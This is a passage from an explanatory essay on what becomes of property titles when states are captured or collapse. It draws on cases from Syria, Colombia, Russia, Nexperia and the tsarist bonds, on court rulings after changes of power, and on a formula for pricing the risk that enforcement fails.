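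Syria's housing ministry has defended older expropriations by saying that ownership passed to public bodies, which deposited compensation under the procedures of the time. Haid Haid, a columnist, argues in Al Majalla's *Syria’s property protests require a national strategy* that this defence gives too little weight to how those transfers came about. Each new building also makes return harder. On 9 October 2026, residents of Dummar, a Damascus neighbourhood, blocked roads to demand their property back or fair compensation.

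The ministry's position has some logic, because voiding every transfer since 2011 would hurt honest buyers and might deter investors the state needs. But the state also benefits from the old seizures, which left public bodies holding valuable land. An owner therefore cannot assume that whoever enforces title after the captor falls will have a reason to honour the older one.

Restitution can also create new victims. In September 2025 security forces violently removed residents of al-Somoriyeh, a mostly Alawite district of Damascus, after members of another community said they had previously owned the land. Al Majalla's *Assad’s legacy of dispossession still felt in post-war Syria* reports that the residents had built their homes over decades on land the state had expropriated. The earlier owners may well have had a just claim, but people were angry that the state seemed to enforce such claims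 selectively and by force, much as its predecessor had. The choice of district also mattered because Assad belonged to the Alawite minority.

Over 4.1 million Syrians need help with housing, land or property problems, according to the *Syria Housing, Land and Property (HLP) Technical Working Group Strategic Framework* (2026). In the Norwegian Refugee Council's survey of 1,200 households in nine governorates, 61% lacked formal property documents. Of the attempts to replace or re-register such documents, 8% had succeeded and 70% were still pending.

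About a fifth of the surveyed households felt at risk of eviction, and only 2% of those had received a written notice. These figures reflect more than capture, since respondents blamed unpaid rent as often as missing documents, and much Syrian housing was informal before the war.

### Forced sales in Colombia

In Colombia, right-wing paramilitary groups captured the state locally while the national government stayed in power. They controlled large rural areas from the 1990s until they demobilised in the mid-2000s, and in many of those areas they could intimidate or bribe the officials who handled land. A common threat to farmers was that if they refused to sell, they would be killed and the buyer would deal with their widows instead.

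In Colombia, a notary certifies who the parties are and that they agree, and the registry records the new owner based on the notary's deed. A farmer who signed to save his life therefore signed the same deed as a willing seller. The price could be a small fraction of the land's value, and the buyer was often a front man who soon sold to a company.

Some notaries even certified the signatures of people who were not there. In the Curvaradó river basin, where oil palm companies moved in after paramilitaries had driven out the inhabitants, a farmer who drowned in 1995 appears as the seller in a deed from 2000. He had owned fewer than 20 hectares, and the deed transferred more than 5,000. Officials at the land reform agency could also declare that a displaced family had abandoned land the state had granted it, then give the plot to somebody else.

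Colombia's Congress responded in 2011 with the Victims and Land Restitution Law. For land lost since 1991, judges must presume in many circumstances that a sale amid violence lacked real consent. Once the claimant shows a link to the land and the displacement, the burden of proof moves to the present holder. A later buyer who loses the land receives compensation only after proving "good faith free of fault", which means having taken active steps to check where the title came from, not just having trusted the register. Syrian owners who have to prove a buyer's bad faith are in a much weaker position than Colombian claimants.

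The registry had legitimised the thefts, but its records now helped to expose them, because a list of dated deeds clearly shows a run of cheap sales in one village in the months after a massacre. Restitution judgments still needed someone to enforce them, however. Armed groups threatened and killed people who led land claims, and some families who won their cases decided not to go back. The government had planned to finish the restitution programme in ten years and has extended it to 2031.

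### Carlsberg and Danone in Russia

Foreign companies that tried to leave Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 faced a subtler form of capture. In April 2023 Putin signed a decree that let the state place assets of owners from "unfriendly" countries under "temporary management". The manager had all of an owner's powers except the power to sell.

On 16 July 2023 Vladimir Putin put the shares of Danone's Russian dairy business and of Baltika, a brewer owned by the Danish company Carlsberg, under the temporary management of the federal property agency. Carlsberg had agreed to sell Baltika to a Russian buyer only weeks before. The registered shareholders stayed the same, but new managers took over. Danone's business was given to a minister in the Chechen government who was a relative of Chechnya's ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov. Taimuraz Bolloev, who had run Baltika years earlier, returned to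 run it again.

In the Nexperia dispute, the Amsterdam court also took control from an owner, Wingtech, that kept its shares. Both measures were formally temporary, but Wingtech could argue its case in court and appeal, while Carlsberg and Danone learned of a decision the president had already made.

Carlsberg, which still had control outside Russia, ended the licences under which Baltika brewed its international brands. Its chief executive said publicly that Russia had stolen the business. Baltika challenged the end of the licences in Russian courts, and Russian police detained senior Baltika employees over a transfer of trademark rights. As at Nexperia, the plants had relied on things that were controlled by the other side in the dispute.

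Both companies eventually left on terms the Russian state controlled. A seller from an "unfriendly" country needs official permission to sell. By late 2024 the price could be no more than 40% of an approved valuation, and the state also required a levy of 35% of that valuation. A seller that bore the whole levy would keep at most 5% of the valuation.

Danone sold its Russian business before Carlsberg did, under somewhat milder rules. Putin lifted the temporary management in March 2024, and two months later Danone completed the sale to Vamin R, a company from Tatarstan, for a reported 17.7 billion roubles, part of which went to repay debts. Carlsberg sold Baltika in December 2024 to a company owned by two Baltika employees. The deal settled the lawsuits and gave Carlsberg about 2.3 billion Danish kroner in cash, along with full ownership of breweries in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan in which Baltika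 had held stakes.

Russia could have confiscated the shares outright. One likely reason it paid for them instead is that a sale signed by the old owner gave the new one a title that foreign courts and business partners would find hard to attack. Carlsberg could also offer to end the trademark dispute. Although the owners' titles gave them no control over a brewery in St Petersburg, their signatures were still worth something to the people who controlled it. Aircraft lessors whose planes stayed in Russia had a similar advantage, since an airline with doubtful title could not safely fly the planes abroad.

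### Whether capture is worse for the old owner

Capture seems worse for an owner than collapse because the police now help the other side. The bargaining over houses in Mogadishu suggests that capture can also reduce what an occupier would pay for the owner's claim. In the earlier example, an occupier facing a one-in-five chance of losing a $100,000 house would pay the owner up to $20,000. If he had a registered deed and a law protected good-faith buyers, the chance might be one in fifty. Her claim would then be worth only $2,000 to him, far less than the $8,000 she would have to spend pursuing it, so she would have no claim worth selling.

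Capture can also corrupt the evidence of ownership. Mogadishu's privately held registers still showed who had owned what in 1991, but a Syrian owner may face a register that a court has lawfully changed. Even if the government changes again, an innocent family may be living in the house, or a tower may have replaced it.

But when a captor takes property through documents, the records also help the old owner, unless the captor burns the archive. Syria's finance ministry knew whom it had seized property from, so one decree could cancel the orders. Colombian investigators could trace a stolen farm from deed to deed. Nobody could do either in the emptied districts of Mogadishu.

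Owners also differ in how much the people who capture the state need them. Soviet officials left some factory owners in charge because they had nobody else to run the factories, and Russia let Carlsberg salvage part of its investment. In a collapse, those owners might have lost their plants to looters within a week. Assad's government, by contrast, needed nothing from a Damascus family with a house on valuable land and a son in exile.

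The claim therefore holds for owners whom the captor wants to remove and can replace, especially once their property has passed to other buyers. It is doubtful for owners with skills, brands or foreign assets that the captor cannot simply take. These cases probably make capture look more reversible than it is, because in three of the four the captor later fell, lost local control or wanted a settlement. The Soviet state, by contrast, lasted 74 years, and by the time it ended, Russian landlords' estates had passed through collective farms and most of the people who remembered the boundaries were dead.

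## Court rulings after a change of power

When rulers fall or break away, judges have to decide which of their laws, sales and confiscations are still valid. Some judges sit in the country itself, under whoever controls it at the time, and others sit abroad, where the goods or money have ended up. Their judgments are good evidence of which titles survive a change of power, but weaker evidence of who kept the property, because several parties that won in court never collected.

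### How a coup becomes law

The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen gave judges a way to think about changes of power. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he traced the validity of each legal rule to a higher one. A bailiff's warrant is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because the legislature passed it under the constitution. No higher rule makes the constitution valid, so lawyers assume that people ought to obey it. Kelsen called this assumption the "basic norm". He thought it made sense only for a legal order that is by and large effective, meaning that people mostly act on it.

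In Kelsen's theory, a single law can stay valid while some people break it, but if the whole legal order stops being effective, every law in it loses its validity, including property law. Revolutionaries have created a new legal order if they get the population to follow their rules, and have committed treason if they fail. Most old statutes continue after a revolution with the same content, but Kelsen held that they then draw their validity from the new order. A family whose deed is thirty years older than the revolution therefore holds its land under the new rulers' law, which those rulers can change.

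In *State v. Dosso*, Pakistan's Supreme Court held that a successful coup is a recognised way of changing a constitution. President Iskander Mirza had abrogated the constitution and declared martial law on 7 October 1958, twenty days before the judgment. The case concerned a man whom a council of tribal elders had convicted of murder. A lower court had ruled for him because trial by elders breached the constitution's guarantee of equality before the law. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, citing Kelsen, held that the coup had validly changed the constitution. The guarantee therefore no longer applied, and the elders' decision stood. Mirza had kept most other laws in force, so the coup did not disturb ordinary land titles. On the night of the judgment, General Ayub Khan, whom Mirza had put in charge of martial law, forced Mirza out and took the presidency.

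Munir's critics object that Kelsen was describing how lawyers treat a revolution that has already succeeded, and nobody could know whether a coup less than three weeks old had succeeded. The ruling probably helped the coup succeed, because officials who wondered whether others would obey the generals now knew that the highest court would. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers need the same kind of public signal before they will join a boycott.

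In *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* (1972), Pakistan's Supreme Court rejected its earlier ruling in *Dosso* and called a later military ruler, Yahya Khan, a usurper. Yahya had lost power four months earlier. The judges still let closed transactions stand, along with acts that the ordinary running of the country had required. In 1977, when another general was in power, the court accepted his martial law as a necessity.

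Rhodesia's judges had a harder case because Britain had not given up its claim to rule the colony. In November 1965 the colony's white-minority government declared independence without Britain's consent, and Britain declared the regime's new laws void. A few days before the declaration, the government had detained Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, under emergency powers that lapsed after three months unless renewed. By the time the legislature renewed them, it had lost its lawful authority. Madzimbamuto's wife, Stella, sued the minister responsible, Desmond Lardner-Burke.

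The Rhodesian judges argued over Kelsen at length. Most did not call the regime fully lawful, but held that it was the only government in effective control and that courts had to give effect to at least some of its measures. Stella Madzimbamuto appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the colony's highest court, and won in July 1968. The majority held that a usurper cannot be the lawful ruler while the legitimate government is still trying to regain control. They did not object to the result in *Dosso*, since nobody in Pakistan had been contesting power. Lord Pearce dissented and would have upheld acts needed for the ordinary running of the country, provided they did not directly help the rebellion.

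The regime ignored the Privy Council's ruling and kept Madzimbamuto in detention. Within two months, Rhodesia's own appeal judges declared the regime lawful and stopped treating the Privy Council's decisions as binding. The judges were right that prison guards would obey the regime, which lasted until 1979.

In Britain, however, the Privy Council's view also affected people who had nothing to do with the rebellion. In *Adams v. Adams* (1970), an English court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office under the rebel regime.

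### Deeds and debts of the Confederacy

American judges had been more forgiving of the acts of rebel governments a century earlier. After the Civil War, millions of people in the South held deeds, marriage certificates and debts that had passed through the offices of rebel states. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court worked out which of these to honour.

Before the Civil War, Texas owned United States government bonds. In January 1865 its Confederate authorities agreed to sell some of them to George White and John Chiles in return for medicines and cotton cards, which are combs for preparing the fibre for spinning. The goods never arrived. The new Texas government sued to recover the bonds from White, Chiles and people who had bought from them.

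Texas won. Chief Justice Salmon Chase held that secession had been void and Texas had never left the Union, so the state that owned the bonds still existed. Acts of the unlawful legislature were generally valid if they were "necessary to peace and good order", such as those governing marriage, inheritance and the transfer of land. Acts that furthered the rebellion were void, and Chase included the bond sale among them because the board that made it existed to supply the war. He also held that the buyers had been on notice of the defect. In 1885 the court overruled that part of the decision, in favour of people who had bought such bonds in good faith.

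*Thorington v. Smith*, later in 1869, dealt with a private sale. In November 1864 Thorington sold land in Alabama for $45,000. The buyers paid $35,000 in Confederate notes and promised the other $10,000 in "dollars". After the war they had the land but argued that they owed nothing, because a contract payable in Confederate currency was illegal.

The court let Thorington collect. Chase reasoned that the Confederacy had held the region by overwhelming force, that its notes were almost the only money there, and that people who used them for ordinary business were not aiding the rebellion. But the parties had meant Confederate dollars by "dollars", so Thorington could recover only what those had been worth in United States money when he made the sale. At that month's market rates, $10,000 in Confederate notes was worth several hundred United States dollars.

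Confiscation fared worse than either. During the war the Confederacy seized debts that Southerners owed to Northerners and made the debtors pay its officials instead. In *Williams v. Bruffy*, decided in the 1870s, the court held that a Virginian's estate still owed Pennsylvania merchants for goods, even though it had paid the Confederacy. Justice Stephen Field wrote that the validity of a rebel government's acts against the parent state and its citizens depends on whether the rebel government finally succeeds. If it does, courts uphold its acts from the beginning, and if it fails, "all such acts perish with it". This is close to Kelsen's test, but Field had hindsight that the judges in Pakistan lacked.

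### Plywood, liqueur and sugar

If the goods have reached another country, a court there usually looks to its own government's position on the new regime. The Luther company made plywood at a mill in north-western Russia. Soviet officials seized the mill and its stock in 1919 under a 1918 nationalisation decree. In 1920 a Soviet trade delegation sold some of the plywood to James Sagor & Co. in London, and Luther sued when the wood arrived. Sagor had the wood and a title from the Soviet state, while Luther claimed it under its older title.

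Luther won in December 1920, because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government and the judge would not treat its decree as law. Sagor appealed. In April 1921 the Foreign Office wrote that Britain now recognised the Soviets as Russia's de facto government. The Court of Appeal held that this recognition applied from when the Soviets took power, so the seizure had been a valid act of a government on its own territory. It also rejected the argument that confiscation without compensation was too immoral to recognise. Sagor kept the plywood, although nothing about the mill, the decree or the sale had changed since the first ruling.

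A state's confiscation normally covers only property within its territory. France expelled the Carthusian monks who made Chartreuse liqueur, and a French liquidator took over their business. The monks went on making the liqueur in Spain. In *Lecouturier v. Rey* (1910), the House of Lords held that they still owned the trademark in England, where French law could not transfer it. Carlsberg later had similar protection outside Russia for brands that Baltika had brewed.

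*Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964) was about money owed for sugar. An American broker, Farr, Whitlock & Co., had agreed to buy the sugar from a Cuban company with mostly American shareholders. Cuba nationalised the company in August 1960, before the ship sailed. To get the cargo out, the broker signed a second contract with a Cuban state bank. The sugar went to Morocco and the broker's customer paid for it, but the broker refused to pay Cuba. The money, about $175,000, went to Peter Sabbatino, whom a New York court had put in charge of the old company's assets there.

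Two lower courts ruled against Cuba because the seizure broke international law. The Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one. It held that, under the "act of state" doctrine, American courts should not judge whether a recognised foreign government validly took property on its own soil, unless a treaty or another clear agreement settles the legal principles. The court found that the United States had not withdrawn recognition of Cuba's government by breaking off diplomatic relations. Justice John Harlan worried mainly that judges could interfere with diplomacy while achieving very little for owners as a group.

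Congress objected and within months passed a law requiring courts to hear such cases. The lower courts applied it to Sabbatino's case and dismissed Cuba's claim, so Cuba never received the money despite having won in the Supreme Court. The old company's investors benefited because the payment for one cargo happened to be in New York. They did not recover the plantations, and other Americans who lost property in Cuba had to rely on a claims process.

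### Aircraft that stayed in Russia

Airliners are easier to trace than sugar, and a register abroad records who owns each one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign leasing companies cancelled their leases with Russian airlines and demanded their aircraft back. On 10 March the Russian government banned the export of aircraft. By 22 March, Russia had "already transferred almost 800 aircraft" and was keeping them, according to a Russian minister quoted in *Billions up in the air*, an article by Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that acted for one of the insurers.

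The airlines had possession of the planes, but the lessors could still try to use their title to regain control of them outside Russia. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, describes how AerCap, the largest lessor, tried to do this. AerCap tracked a plane until it left Russian airspace, cancelled the lease, and obtained a letter from the registering authority confirming that the aircraft's airworthiness certificate was suspended. It then asked the aviation authority at the destination to ground the plane.

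Repossession worked mainly when the airline cooperated. AerCap recovered 18 of the 28 aircraft it had leased to a group of airlines with Turkish links, most of them already abroad when the war began, and all but one with the airline's help. Azur Air told AerCap that its crew would land a plane in Egypt, "pull some of the circuit plugs" and report a technical fault so that AerCap could have the plane arrested. Egypt, under pressure from Russia, still held it for months. Egyptian and Dominican officials let several other aircraft leave despite AerCap's requests.

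A court order can achieve little against a determined state, as a case in Sri Lanka showed. An Aeroflot plane landed there on 2 June 2022, and AerCap obtained an order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened to withdraw an arrangement for supplying oil and gas, and Aeroflot announced it would stop flying to the country. Sri Lanka released the plane four days after it landed.

The lessor DAE did not recover an engine part from Russia even with a Russian judgment in its favour. In 2020 a court in Tatarstan confirmed that DAE was entitled to the part, which was held by a bankrupt airline. In July 2022 the airline's bankruptcy manager said she was ready to hand it over. Butcher concluded, on what he called very thin evidence, that the export ban kept it in Russia.

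The lessors therefore sued their insurers in London. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's summary. The lessors had "all risks" cover, which excluded war and government seizure, and "war risks" cover, which included much of what the "all risks" cover excluded. The two groups of insurers disagreed about whether the airlines or the Russian state had caused the loss.

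Butcher first had to decide whether the owners had lost the aircraft, since everyone knew where they were. He found that it became more likely than not that they had permanently lost possession on 10 March 2022, the day of the export ban. Some airlines had still been returning planes before then, but he thought Russian airlines could be expected to obey a formal ban whatever they would have preferred. The war-risks insurers argued that an owner has not lost possession while it can still exercise any benefit of ownership, but Butcher disagreed. Some lessors had since sold their titles in settlements with the Russian side, and he saw no contradiction in selling the title to an aircraft they had lost.

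Butcher also held that a government order need not be legally valid to count as a war risk, because the policies expressly covered acts of military and de facto governments. Coverage therefore depended on whether the ban was effective, and AerCap did not have to prove that Russia had broken any law.

AerCap claimed for 116 aircraft and 15 engines. The cause of the loss mattered a great deal because AerCap had sought roughly $2 billion under its all-risks cover, while its war-risks cover had a limit of $1.2 billion. It won just over $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Its legal costs were £81 million, and the insurers had to pay 65% of them, according to the aviation news site ch-aviation.

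Butcher refused the insurers permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal granted it to Chubb, Fidelis and Lloyd's on 31 March 2026. According to the barristers' chambers 7KBW, the issues include how to interpret the insurance cover and whether there had been a total loss. The appeal therefore puts the main award at risk. The litigation did not bring the planes back, and most were still carrying passengers in Russia in June 2025, according to another set of chambers, 4 Pump Court (2025).

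### Dutch orders and Chinese factories

No insurer covers the loss in the Nexperia dispute. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chipmaker's chief executive in October 2025, managers in Europe complied. On 18 October the Chinese unit told its employees to take orders only from managers in China, according to Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025).

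Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) says that the Chinese entities then refused to pay for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. It says they also opened bank accounts without authorisation, told customers to pay into them, and misappropriated the company seals. In China a document bearing a company's seal usually binds the company, so whoever holds the seal can sign contracts and deal with banks in its name. The managers in the Netherlands could still prove that their company owned these units, but they no longer had the seals that Chinese banks and officials look for.

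The factories mattered because about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from the plant in Dongguan, its manager told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The plant resumed work under the Chinese managers. In October 2026, Nexperia was still complaining that it could not get financial data from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

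On 1 December 2026 Nexperia reported that this had led it to remove five Chinese units from its accounts from 1 October 2025 and record one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Accounting rules let a parent company include a subsidiary's results only while it controls the subsidiary. Nexperia's 2025 revenue was almost unchanged at $2.04 billion, which suggests that it could keep serving much of its market from elsewhere.

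Nexperia and its owner, Wingtech, each hold title to a business that the other side runs. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan for Nexperia and still owns it, but cannot vote most of the shares. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and its own shares had lost over 70% of their value that year by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

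Wingtech and Nexperia have each sued in courts that can help them. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia. Nexperia is suing in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, and a Dutch court has granted it an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports. If Nexperia wins, the most obvious asset a Dutch bailiff could seize is Wingtech's stake in Nexperia.

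A settlement might change legal title to match actual control. Wingtech says the officials the court put in charge proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take a controlling stake in the rest, which it called expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company.

### Whom the judges followed

A country's own judges have mostly accepted whoever was firmly in control, and condemned usurpers after they lost power. Published judgments may exaggerate how willing judges were, because those who refuse to accept a new regime often resign or lose their posts. The Rhodesian judge John Fieldsend resigned in 1968, and the cases then went to colleagues who would serve the regime.

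Foreign courts have been more independent of the new rulers but have deferred to their own governments. In Luther v Sagor (1921), the English Court of Appeal ruled against a company whose plywood the Soviets had seized, because a Foreign Office letter confirmed that Britain now recognised the Soviet government. In Banco Nacional de Cuba v Sabbatino, Cuba won in the US Supreme Court in 1964 but later lost its claim to the proceeds of expropriated sugar because Congress changed the law. An owner's chances in a foreign court can therefore change with that country's diplomacy, even if the legal arguments stay the same.

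How the holder acquired a title also matters. Judges have had practical reasons to uphold ordinary sales and inheritances under almost any regime, because millions of people depend on them and cancelling them would punish the wrong people. They have had much less reason to protect titles to property that a failed regime confiscated or sold to pay for its war. If the regime lasts, however, even titles that come from its confiscations can become good, which benefited Sagor's customers.

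For an owner who has lost control, the title is then mainly a claim on people in other countries. A buyer of the stolen goods, a bank holding the proceeds or an insurer may have assets that a working court can reach, and may pay to avoid losing them. AerCap needed an insurance contract as well as its title to bring a claim against the insurers in London. It also needed a place outside the upheaval where courts still worked and insurers expected to have to pay.

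## What lost titles turned out to be worth

Some owners who lost control of an asset sold the title to speculators, others waited decades for compensation, and a few got the asset back. Market or government figures exist for many of these outcomes, and a short formula makes them comparable.

### Pricing the risk of failure

Suppose an owner receives *c* from a building at the end of each year. Just after each payment, there is a chance *h* that enforcement fails for good. If it does, the owner has only the title's residual value at that point, *R*. A safe investment earns a rate *r*.

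Call the title's value today *V*. A year from now, the owner will have *c*, plus either a title still worth *V* (with probability 1 − *h*) or *R* (with probability *h*). The title is as good an investment as the safe one if this comes on average to (1 + *r*)*V*:

(1 + *r*)*V* = *c* + (1 − *h*)*V* + *hR*

Subtracting *V* from both sides and collecting the terms gives:

*V* = (*c* + *hR*)/(*r* + *h*)

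When *R* is zero, this is the formula Jacoby and Minten used for rice plots in Madagascar. The table shows the value of a title that pays 1 a year when *r* is 5%.

| Yearly chance that enforcement fails | Value if nothing is left afterwards (*R* = 0) | Value if a quarter is left (*R* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 6.4 |

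A title loses value well before enforcement fails. If the risk of failure is 5% a year and the title would then be worthless, it has already lost half its price, although the courts and police are working and will probably still be working in ten years. At 20%, it has lost four-fifths, although the owner still has a four-in-five chance of another normal year.

The formula assumes that the danger stays constant forever, which exaggerates the effect of a short crisis. If the risk is 20% for two years and then disappears, the title with no residual value is worth about 13 at the start, compared with 4 if the risk never ends. So a price can fall because people expect a higher risk or a longer crisis, and the price alone doesn't show which.

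The other unknown is *R*. People have had to guess it while enforcement still worked, and we can compare some of their guesses with what they or their heirs eventually received.

### Tsarist bonds in Paris and London

On 8 February 1918 the Soviet government published a decree repudiating the bonds of the tsarist state. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck 2004) gives the daily Paris prices of one of them, a 1906 bond that paid 5% a year. The day after the decree, it traded at 55% of par, the face value that Russia had promised to repay. It lost less than 3% over the following week and never fell below 45% of par before the end of 1919. In October 1919, when anti-Bolshevik armies were advancing on Petrograd and Moscow, it reached 62.5%.

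Investors had partly expected the decree. Rumours in January had pushed the price from 56% to below 51%, and it recovered when the French government guaranteed that month's interest. *Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* (Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz, 2008) follows a similar bond from 1909 over a longer period, from January 1916 to August 1919. The bond's Paris price averaged 72% of par before the borrower repudiated the debt and 48% afterwards, about two-thirds of the earlier level.

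Buyers of the repudiated Russian bonds could hope to be repaid in four ways. The Soviets might change their minds, and hinted several times that they would. Their enemies might win the civil war, and Admiral Kolchak, who led the White forces in Siberia, had promised to honour the debt. Poland, Ukraine or another new state might take on a share of it. The French government might also pay, as it had for about half the value of some repudiated Mexican bonds in the 1860s. France had encouraged its citizens to lend to Russia, and 1.6 million of them registered claims in 1919.

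These events could support the price even if each was unlikely. If each had a one-in-four chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 68%. But they were not really independent. Bernal and colleagues point out that a Soviet promise to repay could even lower the price in Paris if it made a French rescue less likely.

Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005) report in *Hope springs eternal* that the bond's largest unexplained price movements in 1918 mostly followed news about rescues by other governments. In 1919 they followed talks with the Soviets and the fortunes of the White armies. Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck call this a "peso problem", in which prices allow for a dramatic event that never happens, and so look foolish afterwards even if they were reasonable at the time. Because the civil war happened only once, we cannot tell from the prices whether buyers judged the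 odds well or were too hopeful.

Bernal and colleagues compared the 1909 bond's prices in London and Paris to isolate the effect of hopes for a French rescue. Wartime rules prevented anyone from buying in one city to sell in the other. Average prices were almost identical before the repudiation. Afterwards, the London price averaged 45% of par, three points below the Paris price, and daily movements in the two markets became almost unrelated. The researchers attribute the gap to French investors' expectation that their government would step in, which British investors had much less reason to share.

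That gap is only a small part of the price. Oosterlinck had thought the bonds most likely kept their value because investors hoped France would take over the debt, but investors in London paid nearly as much without expecting that. Either the other three hopes accounted for most of the value, or British holders were also counting on help from their own government. They had some reason to, since Britain had agreed in January 1918 to exchange certain Russian Treasury bills for its own bonds.

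The quoted prices may also overstate what the bonds were worth. Trading in Paris nearly stopped for months at a time, and in December 1917 a French financial newspaper reported that sellers could not find buyers. A family with a few bonds could perhaps get the quoted price in a busier month, but a bank trying to sell thousands probably could not.

How much holders recovered in the next few years depended largely on their nationality. Japan bought the Russian bonds back from its citizens, who lost nothing. Italy exchanged its citizens' bonds for Italian state bonds at about half of par. French holders could put some of their unpaid Russian interest coupons towards a new French war loan in 1918, but had to wait for anything more.

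### What governments settled for

Private owners could seldom sue a foreign state for a confiscation, so they depended on their governments to negotiate. The usual result is a lump-sum settlement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission of the United States* explains that the foreign state makes one payment and the other government gives up all its citizens' claims of that kind. A domestic commission then decides which claims are valid and divides the money.

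The British settlement with the Soviet Union took 68 years. In *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*, Denza and Poulsen (2023) reconstruct it from government archives and from the experience of Eileen Denza, who helped negotiate it for the Foreign Office. Britain could have pressed harder, but successive governments cared more about trade with the Soviet Union. They also feared the Soviet counterclaim of about £2 billion for the troops Britain had sent against the Bolsheviks in the civil war. In 1972 the Foreign Office's own lawyers privately concluded that the intervention had no legal justification.

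The talks succeeded in 1986 because the Soviet Union wanted to sell bonds in London, which the Bank of England would not allow while the old ones were unpaid. Each side dropped its claims, and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Settlement of Mutual Financial and Property Claims* (1986) gave each government "full title to the assets remaining in their respective territories". The Soviet Union thus received legal title to the mines and factories it already controlled, and Britain received title to the tsarist money that had been in London banks since the revolution, apart from £2.65 million that it handed over.

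British claimants shared £62.4 million of that bank money. According to *Foreign Compensation* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, this was 54.78% of the assessed value of the successful claims. The assessors used face values and added nothing for interest or inflation. Denza and Poulsen estimate that, after inflation, British investors recovered about 2% of what Russia had owed them.

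France settled a decade later, in agreements of 1996 and 1997. Russia promised $400 million for all French claims from before 9 May 1945, and the French government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that this was the best France could have hoped for. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* puts the French claim at about $30 billion, of which $400 million would be just over 1%, but it doesn't give the share that was interest. The claims registered after the First World War came to more than 11 billion francs, or about $2.1 billion at the pre-war exchange rate, and $400 million is about 19% of that original sum.

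In 1979, shortly after establishing diplomatic relations, the United States and China settled American claims for property and other losses under the People's Republic. The US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 381 awards worth $196.9 million without interest. China paid $80.5 million in instalments until 1984, so each claimant received up to $1,000 and then 39.03% of the principal. The department's older *Table of Completed Programs* gives 47.50%, but that would have cost more than the fund held.

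The last column of the table shows what each payment was worth at the time of the loss, discounted at 5% a year, which is about what Tsarist bonds had paid.

| Settlement | Years from loss to agreement | Share of the accepted or registered claim paid | Interest counted in the claim? | Value of that share at the time of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the Soviet Union, 1986 | 68 | 54.78% | No | 2% |
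| France and Russia, 1996–97 | 79 | About 19% (rough estimate) | No | 0.4% |
| United States and China, 1979 | Up to 30 | $1,000 plus 39.03% | No | About 9% |

The owners therefore lost more from the wait than from the negotiators' concessions. For a title worth 20 in safe times, the residual value *R* is about 0.4 with the British outcome and about 1.8 with the Chinese one. Both are well below the 5 used in the earlier example, yet investors in Paris in 1918 were in effect assuming about 13. At a yearly risk of 20%, the formula gives the title a value of 14.4 with their assumption and 4.3 with the British outcome. Mistaken hopes about compensation can thus keep a title's price high for years before enforcement fails.

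Owners who sold early usually did better than those who held on. A Londoner who paid 45 for a tsarist bond in 1918 and left it to his heirs got them about 55 some seventy years later.

The share paid depended more on what the other state wanted and how much of its money was within reach than on the quality of the owners' documents, which made little difference. An American programme for claims against the Soviet Union, completed in 1959, paid the first $1,000 of each claim and less than 10% of the rest. Claimants against Vietnam later received all their principal and 80% of their interest, because the United States had frozen enough Vietnamese money to pay them. Aircraft lessors who lost planes in Russia in 2022 won their insurance case within about three years, far faster than any of these governments settled.

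Keeping an asset in a stable country did not always protect it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had deposited gold with the Bank of England before the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. In 1968 the British government used the gold, then worth about £6 million, to pay Britons who had lost property in the annexation. Britain had never fully recognised the annexation, so it was taking the property of states that it still accepted as legally existing. The three countries regained independence in 1991 and asked for their gold. The Foreign Office accepted that it owed compensation, and John Major's government repaid them.

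### Claims against Cuba

Cuba has never settled or paid any of the American claims for property it seized. An American commission examined 8,821 claims and certified 5,913 of them, with a principal of $1.9 billion, but the US Department of Justice lists the fund for paying them at $0. The certified claims earn simple interest of 6% a year, according to *US Cuba Certified Claims Background and Frequently Asked Questions* by Poblete Tamargo, a law firm that represents claimants. That interest has brought the total for property seized in 1960 to more than $9 billion.

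Ukraine's claimants might face the same difficulty. A House of Lords committee has pointed out that the convention setting up an international claims commission for the war provides no fund to pay its awards, as Scottish Legal News' *Lords* reports.

Congress gave the Cuban certificates another use in 1996. The Helms-Burton Act lets Americans sue companies that "traffic" in property Cuba confiscated, potentially for three times the value of the claim, though presidents suspended that part of the law until 2019. Courts generally have to accept the commission's valuation, according to the US Department of Justice's *Current Programs*, so claimants don't need to prove the value of property that may no longer exist.

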